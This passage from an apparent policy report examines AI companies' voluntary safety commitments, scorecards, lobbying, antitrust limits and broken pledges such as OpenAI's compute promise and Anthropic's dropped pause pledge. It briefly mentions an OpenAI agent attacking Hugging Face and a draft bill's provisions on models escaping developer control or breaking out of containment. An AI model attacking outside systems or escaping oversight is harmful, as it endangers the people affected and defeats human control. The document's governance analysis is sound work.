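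Half of the signatories, ten companies, had published safety frameworks. The Seoul commitments had little to do with three of the frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit. But Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs in February 2025, which is hard to explain unless the deadline mattered to them.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, applied a stricter test by checking whether each company had done everything it promised, not merely whether a document existed. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025) reports that most had not. The group's examples of companies that fell short included Meta, even though it had published a framework on time.

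xAI's draft was a clear case of meeting a deadline in form only. One of its proposed measures was the Virology Capabilities Test, on which expert virologists scored about 22% and the best models of January 2025 about 35%. In the space for the limit, xAI (2025) wrote "X%", with 15% as an example, and left the real number for a future version.

xAI then set itself a deadline of 10 May 2025 for the final version and missed it, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The company's fuller *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is dated 20 August, just over three months after its own deadline and six months after the Seoul one.

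By December, California's new law had given xAI another reason to publish. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) says it complies with that law, and the company issued another version in June 2026. Outsiders therefore can't credit these later versions to the Seoul promise alone.

Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had still not published a framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They were almost 16 months late.

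### What reviewers found in the frameworks

The AI Safety Index is the newest broad scorecard and the fourth in a series that began in 2024. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and grouped it under 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators within each area as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score, where 4.0 is an A.

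| Company | Overall, summer 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Framework promised at Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | Published |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | Published |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | C | Published |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | C- | D- | Published |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | D- | C- | Not published |
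| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | C- | Did not sign |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F | Published |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D- | Did not sign |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | Not published |

Four of the eight companies with an earlier grade did worse than in the previous edition, and only Meta did better. The lowest marks, none above a D+, were for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

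The Future of Life Institute concluded that companies were publishing fuller safety frameworks with "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. At OpenAI, senior leaders can overrule the internal group that advises on safety. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which body could stop a release without the executives' agreement. xAI had set thresholds but had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. The institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, which concerns how they act under pressure rather than whether they publish on time.

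These criticisms suggest that the Seoul deadline got companies to publish documents more reliably than it got them to set limits. The documents still have some value. Critics could point out that xAI's thresholds don't lead to any decision only because xAI had published them. The company also got a slightly better grade for its framework than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had published none. The institute attributed those two companies' marks largely to Chinese regulation.

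The institute also sent the companies a questionnaire, and the answers included some information they hadn't published. OpenAI, for example, answered that it had no written policy requiring it to notify an outside body of serious incidents. Five companies replied, but xAI did not, for the first time since the series began.

The grades for current harms come closer to measuring conduct, because they draw partly on benchmarks that other organizations run on the companies' models. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud outscored Meta on current harms, though Meta did much better on risk assessment and governance, where the experts rely more on what companies disclose. This gives reason to doubt that the company that discloses the most always has the safest models. But the grades for current harms also reflect privacy, military work and the handling of past incidents, not just the safety of the models.

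### The 2024 accord on AI and elections

In February 2024, 20 technology companies promised to take "reasonable precautions" against the use of AI to deceive voters (PBS, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, 2024). Others joined later, bringing the total to 27. The companies made eight commitments, such as labelling AI-generated content and telling the public what they were doing. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute that works on elections, called the pledges "entirely unenforceable".

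A year later, the Brennan Center checked on the signatories in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). They had three chances to report their progress. In May 2024 Mark Warner, then chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked them what they had done, and 85% gave at least some information. Fewer than half sent an update for the accord's website that September. When the center wrote to all 27 in December, 12 replied.

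Across the three, the companies addressed an average of 66% of their commitments. Some of their statements were too general to check. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, without describing what they did. Google, by contrast, cited €25 million for a fund that supports fact-checkers.

Companies responded much better to Warner than to the Brennan Center, which suggests that they take a request more seriously when it comes from someone who can hold hearings or write laws. Timing may also explain the difference, because the senator asked months before the American election and the Brennan Center asked after it.

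The ratings depended heavily on how much a company chose to write. The centre's appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), rated Google's promise to educate the public "partially met" based on a vague sentence in its website update and "met" based on its detailed letter to Warner. About two-thirds of the "not met" ratings went to companies that hadn't sent a report. The centre accepted the companies' statements as true because the accord gave outsiders no way to audit them. It recommended that signatories to any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits, with outside experts supervising the auditors.

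The Brennan Center noted that there is no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the result of a major election in 2024. This doesn't show that the accord worked, because the same might have happened without it.

### Did a deadline help?

Seoul signatories delivered 50% of the frameworks they had promised, and White House signatories met 53% of the indicators. Ten companies signed both sets of promises, but the two groups are otherwise different, so the similar figures are weak evidence that a deadline makes no difference.

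| Company | White House indicators met by the end of 2024 (no deadline) | Safety framework published by early 2025 (deadline) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 of 30 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 24 of 30 | Yes |
| Google | 23 of 30 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 22 of 30 | Yes |
| Amazon | 20 of 30 | Yes |
| Meta | 20 of 30 | Yes |
| IBM | 16 of 30 | No, only a summary of existing practices |
| Nvidia | 15 of 30 | No |
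| Cohere | 13 of 30 | Yes |
| Inflection | 11 of 30 | No |

Seven of the ten companies published the framework, and together the ten met 63% of the White House indicators. With so few companies, the difference between 70% and 63% is not meaningful. The tasks also differ, because publishing one document is simpler than doing 30 things, some demanding and some trivial. More notably, mostly the same companies did well on both, with Cohere as the exception, so which company made the promise seems to have mattered more than whether the promise had a date.

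The deadline let outsiders say that Mistral was late, and by how long. IBM had published no evidence of the red teaming it promised in 2023, but it can't be called late because it never agreed to a completion date.

The elections accord applied for a limited period, which gave outsiders a clear time to judge it. But Just Security criticized the accord for lacking concrete benchmarks. When the period ended, the Brennan Center could list the companies that had reported little, but it couldn't establish which companies had broken their promises.

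### Why a good score may not mean good conduct

All of these scorecards rely heavily on what companies disclose. Adobe, for example, does some internal red teaming, but Wang and colleagues gave it no point because it hadn't made clear which risks the tests cover. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised the White House that they would publish evidence, so some may have kept a promise without getting credit. Scores can also be too high. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

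Suppose that eight of ten companies test their models for dangerous biological knowledge but only four publish the results. A scorecard based on publications would put compliance at 40%. If criticism persuaded the other four to publish, the score would rise to 80% even though no company had done more testing. The models would be no safer, though the public would benefit because outsiders could examine four more sets of results.

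A score also can't show what a company did because of its promise. If OpenAI had already met 20 of the 30 indicators in July 2023, the White House commitments could account for at most five of its 25 points. Nobody can work out the real figure from a single round of grading at the end of 2024. Some of the practices, such as paying outsiders who find security flaws, were common in the software industry long before 2023.

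Rankings also depend on what graders choose to count. Wang and colleagues wrote seven indicators for public reporting and three for weight security, so reporting counts more than twice as much in the total. If all eight commitments count equally, the average falls from 53% to 49%, and Microsoft moves narrowly ahead of Google.

Companies can rank very differently when a scorecard measures different things. IBM, which met about half of the White House indicators, came first with 95 points out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic ranking of how much companies reveal about their models. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum ranked in the middle, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, but the researchers had added new indicators and companies, so not all of the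 drop should be read as growing secrecy.

Organizations that publish scorecards may have an interest in the results. The Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026, and low grades for voluntary efforts help its case. Its AI Safety Index also includes indicators for whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence. A company could reasonably oppose that prohibition and still keep all its promises. But these are only two of 37 indicators, and outside experts set the grades. The institute also publishes the evidence it gives them, so a company that disputes its grade can point out any errors.

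Repeated grading can reduce some of these problems. The institute kept 35 of its indicators from the previous edition, and it collected its latest evidence almost four months before the White House Accord. Its 2026 grades could therefore serve as a baseline for judging the Accord. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai didn't sign, so they could serve as rough comparisons. But laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, between the Accord's two deadlines. If the American companies' grades rise next year, it will be hard to tell how much was due to the Accord and how much to the threat of fines under those laws.

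## Members' business interests and what they lobby for

Companies that signed the same text have received very different compliance scores, perhaps partly because the same promise burdens some businesses much more than others. Closed-model developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models but keep the weights secret. Open-weight developers publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. Chip sellers such as Nvidia supply both groups, and cloud providers such as Amazon rent out the computers that models run on.

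### What each kind of business gains or loses

| Business | Testing rules and audits | Duties to publish | Slower releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-model developer | Affordable for a large company, and a good result reassures customers, but auditors see its secrets | Can reveal its methods to rivals | Loses sales, unless its rivals slow down too |
| Open-weight developer | Hard to satisfy if the rule covers versions that other people have altered | Cheaper, because anyone can already examine the model | Loses users to models already on the market, but can catch up if only the leaders slow down |
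| Chip seller | Almost no direct cost | Almost no direct cost | Sells fewer chips if customers train fewer models |
| Cloud provider | Small cost, and cautious customers such as banks may buy more | Can compare models more easily | Earns less from training, but can still rent out existing models |

Investors seem to think slower AI development would hurt chip sellers. AI chip stocks fell worldwide when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, according to Under30CEO's *AI Regulation Fight Splits the Industry in Two Camps*.

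Open-weight developers have the most to fear from strict testing rules. If OpenAI discovers a dangerous ability after releasing a model, it can add a filter or withdraw the model, but a company that has published a model's weights can't get them back.

Many companies belong in several rows, and they can move between rows. Google sells closed models, designs chips and runs a cloud business. In August 2026 Meta said it would open-source Muse Spark 1.2, one of its most powerful models, and its shares rose (International Business Times, *Meta Shares Rise After Open Sourcing a Powerful AI*, 2026). Three days later IBM, Meta's main partner in promoting open-source AI, announced that it would help OpenAI sell to large businesses (IBM, 2026).

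These differences limit what an alliance can agree on. Suppose a compulsory three-month delay before each release would gain two closed-model developers 5 points each, because it slows the competitors behind them. An open-weight developer would lose 4 points and a chip seller 3. The four companies together would gain 3 points, but two of them would refuse to sign. The two winners could pay the losers to agree, though rivals seldom do that. More likely, all four will settle for a text that hurts none of them, such as a promise that each company will decide for itself how long to test. The White House Accord is much like this, since each signatory chooses its own controls and auditor.

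### The AI Alliance and the business of open models

An alliance can avoid some of these conflicts by admitting mostly companies that want the same thing. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than 50 other organizations, including the chip makers AMD and Intel, the model-sharing site Hugging Face, NASA, many universities and the Partnership on AI. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI were missing, as ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* pointed out.

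The corporate founders had good commercial reasons to promote open AI. Meta benefits when outsiders improve the tools around its models, and AI Alliance members have since contributed directly to Llama Stack, software built around Meta's Llama models. AMD and Intel, which compete with Nvidia, benefit from better free software for a wider range of chips. Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, described the group as a challenge to the dominant AI companies. Those companies also had commercial reasons to avoid open source. Fortune (2023) reported that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said there were "near-term and commercial incentives against open source".

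The AI Alliance's founding statement lists six objectives:

1. Develop benchmarks, evaluation standards and a catalog of vetted safety, security and trust tools.
2. Advance open models, including ones for science and for many languages.
3. Encourage a wider choice of AI chips by improving the software that runs on them.
4. Support training in AI skills and exploratory research.
5. Inform the public and policymakers about AI's benefits, risks and regulation.
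6. Encourage open development of AI in safe and beneficial ways.

None has a date or a number. The catalog of tools is specific enough for an outsider to check, but no member promised to use them or to hold back a model that failed a test.

Critics asked what the AI Alliance's founders meant by "open". In *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate*, Lazzaro (2023) reported that IBM's Sriram Raghavan declined to define the term at the launch and said a working group would define it. Researchers had already called Meta's description of Llama 2 as open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest". Lazzaro suspected that Meta wanted to change the ideals of open source instead of meeting them. Futurum Group's *The Push for Open Systems* suggested that the alliance might be an advocacy group, a standards body and a forum for collaboration all at once.

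By December 2024 the AI Alliance had more than 140 members and 93 active projects. Over 230 people had joined its working group on safety and trust, which produced a guide to safety tools, a classification of risks to test for, a site for comparing benchmarks and an early version of a free testing platform. These are real contributions to safety, and developers outside the group can use them too.

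The members also promised to increase "the breadth of our reach and impact by 10x in 2025", but they never said what they would multiply by ten. Membership didn't grow that much. The group had 205 member organizations by July 2026, according to Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*, less than 50% more than about a year and a half earlier. The members could say they meant the number of people they reached, which nobody could disprove.

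The AI Alliance has engaged in advocacy from the start. In 2024 it favored a veto of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of very large models, arguing that the bill would burden open-source developers, limit start-ups' access to advanced models and make everyone more dependent on closed ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

In June 2025 the AI Alliance split into a research charity and a trade association for advocacy, each with one co-chair from IBM and one from Meta (AI Alliance, 2025). The association warns on its membership page that "the other side is well-organized and well-funded" and that regulation could block open models. Membership fees pay for policy work, and the highest-paying members get a seat on the committee that steers it. The AI Alliance's numerical targets for 2026 include more than $100 million in funding, 500 contributing organizations and 10,000 contributors,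 but none of the targets concerns safety.

The AI Alliance's main technical work is now Project Tapestry, which it launched in April to let institutions in different countries train a shared open model without handing over their data (AI Alliance, 2026). The AI Alliance reported that by 1 September, four sites in India, Australia and the United States had done this on a small scale by exchanging only model weights. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found a start-up, advises the project. The AI Alliance still lists Meta as a member, but its *Leadership* page shows an IBM director as chairman and nobody from Meta on either board.

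The AI Alliance has made hardly any safety promises that a member could break, so it hasn't broken one. But an organization whose members pay it to defend open models would find it very hard to tell one of them not to release a model. The oil spill commission wanted a safety body separate from the industry's lobbying group for much the same reason.

Nvidia formed a similar coalition in July 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, with Microsoft, IBM, Dell and others. OpenAI and Anthropic did not join, according to *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance* (Sweezy, 2026). The founders were responding to an attack on Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent. Hugging Face had tried to defend itself with a Chinese open model, GLM 5.2, and Nvidia argued that defenders need advanced AI that they can inspect and run on their own machines (StartupCafe's *Databricks, Nvidia, Microsoft și alte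 companii IT formează o nouă alianță*). That is a sensible security argument, but running AI this way would also help Nvidia sell chips to many more customers.

### The campaign against a regulator in 2026

Some of the same companies resisted government oversight for much of 2026. In May the White House prepared an executive order that would have created some oversight of powerful new models, but no official licensing. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks persuaded the administration to call it off, while OpenAI supported the order. All three spoke to President Trump in the hours before he postponed the signing, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed an order on advanced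 AI in early June, and within about a day the industry was lobbying Congress harder about the patchwork of state laws (Senator Warren's office's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* (2026)).

The next dispute was over a regulator modeled on FINRA, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed in July. Trump discussed it with Zuckerberg by phone in the week of 17 August. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog* reports two accounts of the call from Politico. A senior White House official said Zuckerberg opposed the idea. Someone else briefed on the call said Zuckerberg hadn't asked Trump to drop it, only to appoint people who shared the president's light-touch views.

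In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had objected to the regulator in separate conversations with Trump. They worried that it would give OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind more power, according to NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang Convinced Trump Not To Set*. The administration then held back from developing the plan.

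Sacks had suggested a voluntary body like the one that sets age ratings for American films, and said that Musk supported it. He compared a government regulator to the offices where Americans queue for driving tests (Exame's *Ligação de Zuckerberg à Casa Branca reabre disputa* (2026)). Constantin observed in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (2026) that industry would have run either body. The dispute was therefore partly about which companies would have the most influence over it.

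The reports of private calls rely on unnamed sources, but Huang and Zuckerberg have made similar arguments in public. Huang said the industry needs no new laws. Zuckerberg argued that customers won't buy AI that works against their interests and that the threat of lawsuits keeps developers careful, according to 24 Канал's *Уся галузь ШІ виступає за регулювання й сповільнення*. He has also written that delaying a model's release by even a month would put American leadership at risk. Meta has an interest in avoiding delays because it plans to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure this year.

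The argument about customers is fairly good for faults that hurt the buyer but much weaker for faults that hurt other people, as the attack on Hugging Face did. The worry about favoring the leading labs deserves more weight, because a regulator funded and staffed by those labs could write rules to suit them.

On 29 September, all three chief executives signed the White House Accord, which lets them choose their auditors. They had previously opposed a regulator they couldn't control. These positions are consistent, so we can infer little from their signatures about whether they would accept a stricter check.

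### Two readings of the labs' calls for rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all asked for some kind of binding rules or joint standards. Companies rarely ask for more regulation, and observers disagree about why these three did.

One explanation is that the labs are stuck in a race. Suppose a lab believes rushed releases endanger everyone, including itself. If it slows down alone, it loses customers, staff and influence, while its rivals carry on. A law that slows everyone would let it be careful without falling behind. On this view, a lab can keep racing and sincerely ask the government to stop the race, just as a company in a prisoner's dilemma can break a promise it wishes everyone would keep. Such a lab should be willing to accept rules that hurt its own business if its rivals must follow them too.

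The other explanation is that the labs want rules that only large companies can afford. A safety team, an outside auditor and a legal department might cost $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and 20% for one that takes in $50 million. Large companies can also help write the rules and choose requirements they already meet. AI Central applies this argument to the White House Accord, whose signatories wrote that its measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations". If Congress did so, the six companies would already comply, while smaller developers would still have to build what the rules require.

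AI Central overstates its case in saying that the signatories had all spent September demanding binding oversight, because Meta and Nvidia had argued against it. But its basic point about fixed costs is sound, whether or not anyone planned the result.

In *The AI distraction machine*, Geoff Mulgan (2026) instead accuses many technology leaders of calling for regulation in public and lobbying against it in private. If he is right, they want credit for asking for regulation, rather than rules that would make the race fair or keep out small rivals.

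### What the bills and lobbying records show

Anthropic's own proposal is a good test, because a draft law shows exactly whom a company wants to bind and how tightly. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with a few congressional offices. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes the main terms:

- **Who is covered.** The framework behind the bill covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion.
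- **Duties.** They would have to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department.
- **Outside checks.** Evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours.
- **Blocking a model.** The department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.
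- **Other authorities.** No other federal agency could suspend a model, and the law would override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

The size thresholds are strong evidence against the simplest version of the incumbent argument, because a start-up below them would have no obligations. A rival would face the costs only once it had become large, though that is also when it would begin to threaten Anthropic.

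Other terms would benefit Anthropic more directly. The government had already used export controls in 2026 to make the company disable Claude Fable 5, so Anthropic had a clear interest in limiting who can stop a model and on what grounds. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft doesn't replace export controls or other federal national security powers. He also said that the risk threshold came from California law and that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass a bill that doesn't limit either state or federal regulation.

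Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, rejected most of this defense. He argued that the government must be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He also objected that the labs would pick the evaluators, who might be the government's only source of information from inside a lab. He noted that the attack on Hugging Face fell far below the threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths. That criticism applies better to blocking models than to reporting incidents, because Cimino says developers would have to report a model that broke out of containment and got into outside systems.

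The draft would let a court stop a lab from using a dangerous model internally, as well as from releasing it, which someone worried about a race would want. But it contains nothing that would slow the whole industry. Cimino said Anthropic was still working on such a measure and on ways to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators. Mowshowitz considers the draft weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act, one of the proposals already before Congress. Overall, the draft looks like it came from a company that wants national rules it could easily accept. That fits neither explanation very well, although a first draft for negotiation may not show everything Anthropic would accept.

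OpenAI's record has changed more. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047 and argued that Congress, not the states, should make such rules. That opposition fits poorly with the incumbent argument, because the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have spared small developers. In 2026 OpenAI supported the executive order that Musk and Zuckerberg opposed, and it reversed its opposition to California safety bills, according to AI Central. Sam Altman also backed a federal framework. By then eight states were suing OpenAI and asking a court to stop it from testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI might want a single federal law out of concern for safety, to avoid more fights with states, or both.

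Lobbying records show the scale of AI companies' lobbying more clearly than its aims. The number of lobbyists working on AI grew by 265% in three years, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026), and 1,448 of them represented software and services companies in 2025. Alphabet and Meta each employ nearly 90 federal lobbyists, Mulgan writes, and the industry spent an estimated $40 million or more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. But American disclosure forms list the bills a company lobbied on, not whether it wanted them to pass, so a lab asking for stricter audits could file the same form as one trying to block them.

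Donations have the same weakness. AI companies and their executives gave or pledged $48.6 million for Trump's inauguration and the White House ballroom, including $1 million from Altman, $750,000 from IBM and $50,000 from Anthropic, according to Public Citizen's *Robo-Trump*. This money may have bought access, but it doesn't show what the donors asked for. Election spending is a little clearer when a group campaigns openly against regulation. A reporter quoted by Mowshowitz found that Meta put $65 million into the 2026 midterm elections and then withdrew $25 million of it.

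### What competitors may lawfully agree on

Even companies that wanted the same safety rules couldn't simply agree on all of them, because antitrust law forbids competitors to limit competition among themselves. If four AI developers tell each other about a new jailbreak and each blocks it, customers can still choose among four competing models, all of them safer. If the developers instead agree to release nothing new until June, customers have to wait, and no developer risks losing them to a faster rival. This second agreement might prevent a disaster, but it restricts what the companies sell, much as a price-fixing cartel might cut production.

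In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, the statement covered information such as attack signatures and defensive measures, not prices, costs, output or business plans. The statement is probably a good guide for AI companies sharing jailbreaks and incident reports, but it doesn't settle whether rivals may discuss their models' capabilities, training spending or release dates.

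Amodei wants a narrow antitrust exemption for such discussions, but current and former officials from both parties doubt that companies need one. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited any lab with a concrete concern to discuss it, and his department is considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the same division, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and that AI companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse", though they also suggest how to structure safety talks.

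The officials are persuasive about threat information, which companies already share. Kanter's second point is weaker, because a company can fix a flaw in its own model without talking to anyone, but it can't remove pressure from its rivals to release early. A joint promise would help most with coordinating release timing, which is also where the law is least clear.

A joint slowdown is more credible if members monitor one another and punish anyone who breaks the agreement, but cartels enforce their agreements the same way. An alliance that adopted these measures could therefore increase its legal risk.

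To reduce their antitrust risk, companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. They can send sensitive information to an independent evaluator instead of to one another, and each can set its own release dates. They can also lobby together for a law that slows everyone, since American courts generally protect joint appeals to government even when the resulting law would hurt competitors. Official guidance would help, but according to Mondaq, it governs only how the agencies use their own discretion. Private plaintiffs and state governments could still sue. Only Congress can grant a true exemption, and a broad one might protect agreements that have little to do with safety.

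### What a motive reveals about a promise

A promise can be just as credible when the motive behind it is selfish. If Anthropic earns more when every developer has to pass an audit, because its customers care about safety and its rivals find audits harder, outsiders have good reason to expect it to keep its promise to be audited. They might still worry that audits will raise prices or keep out small competitors, but that is a separate concern from whether Anthropic will keep its promise.

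Lobbying against a rule is not strong evidence of insincerity either, since a developer that takes safety seriously might oppose a badly written bill. Suppose 40% of sincere companies and 60% of insincere ones would lobby against a particular bill. An outsider who thought a company was 50% likely to be sincere should lower that estimate only to 40% after learning that it lobbied against the bill. The evidence is much stronger if the company opposes a law that would require exactly what it has promised to do, though it may still have an innocent reason, such as a dispute over penalties or paperwork.

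Members' business interests help predict which parts of a promise will fail. Closed-model developers have a strong reason to protect their weights from theft, so outsiders can worry less about that commitment than about promises to publish test results that would embarrass the company or help its rivals. An open-weight developer will probably share technical details freely but be reluctant to delay a release, which it cannot later undo. Nvidia earns most of its income from chips, so it would lose little by promising safety checks on its own models and far more by promising to support a slower industry.

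Members' interests can also show which gaps in a commitment's text matter most. Zuckerberg reportedly asked Trump to choose regulators who favored a light touch, and Meta has since agreed to hire an external auditor. If that report is accurate, outsiders should look especially closely at who selects Meta's auditor, what the auditor can see and whether Meta can dismiss it after an unfavorable audit.

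## What companies did when keeping a promise was costly

Members' business interests only suggest which promises will fail, but outsiders can also look at what companies have done. Since 2023, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each had to choose between keeping a promise and saving time, conserving computing power or protecting secrets.

Individual companies made most of these promises, so they are only indirect evidence about alliances. An alliance might be more likely to keep its promises, because rivals can complain when a member backs out, or less likely, because members can blame one another.

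News reports are also a skewed sample. Suppose companies keep 90 of 100 promises, and journalists cover eight of the ten they break but only nine of the 90 they keep. Readers would see eight failures in 17 stories, or 47%, when the true failure rate is 10%. Failures can also go unreported, as Jiang and colleagues found with climate targets. The cases below can show how promises fail or survive, but not how often they do.

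### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In the 2023 White House commitments, Google promised to publish reports on "all new significant model public releases" within the commitments' scope, and to include the safety tests it had run. At Seoul, it also promised to be open about how it assesses risks and to explain what part, if any, outsiders play.

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025. It published a short model card (a summary of a model's abilities and limits) about three weeks later, and more than a month passed before it gave details of its safety tests. In August, Time magazine reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter.

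Google said that the March version was an experimental release, that it was honouring the Seoul commitments, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model. "Experimental" is a weak excuse, because people could already use the model and the label didn't reduce its risks. But the companies had set no deadline for such reports in either agreement, so critics couldn't name a day on which Google broke its word. Keeping the promise promptly would have been a small burden, perhaps a few weeks' delay to the launch.

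### OpenAI's 20% for alignment research

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out, within four years, how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of "the compute we've secured to date". The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests.

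Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged at the time that the company had a lot more to do. In August 2024 he described the promise differently, as a commitment of at least 20% of computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company".

The two versions could commit very different amounts of computing. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023 and was using 400 a year by 2024. A fifth of the original 100, spread over four years, comes to 5 units a year. A fifth of all the computing used comes to 80 units a year. The second version sounds more generous, but the company decides what counts as a safety effort, and it could include work it needed to do anyway to sell its products.

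Promising a specific number wasn't enough, since OpenAI published no accounts of who used its computers. Outsiders learned of the shortfall only because employees left and talked about it. The case also looks like time inconsistency, because the announcement helped OpenAI recruit researchers in 2023, but each chip it gave them afterwards was one it couldn't use for products.

### What became of Anthropic's pledge to pause

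Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the safety frameworks, in September 2023. In the policy, the company said it would pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. When it announced a revision in 2024, it still described this as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" (announcement reproduced in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*).

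Anthropic had already dropped a smaller promise by May 2025. Its policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), with stricter protections at each higher level, and in 2023 the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it then released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without having fully defined ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. Anthropic later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the original promise had also included detailed tests for warning signs. The company had disclosed the change, but in a marked-up copy of the policy that few people were likely to read.

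The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the unconditional pledge to pause. Time reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised regular public risk reports.

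Outsiders could hope to check at least one condition of the old pledge: whether a model had crossed a published threshold. Under the new pledge, Anthropic's executives judge both conditions themselves, and a company in second place never has to pause.

Yet Anthropic delayed the training of a new model in the autumn of 2026, when no published rule required it to. Outsiders relying on the wording of its policy would have expected less restraint after February, and they would have been wrong, at least for a while. The delay reflects well on Anthropic's intentions, but the pledge still looks rather weak, because the company kept it while doing so required little sacrifice and rewrote it when it might have required more.

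### Promises that depend on rivals

Other developers also make their safeguards depend on what competitors do. OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025 so that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar footnote.

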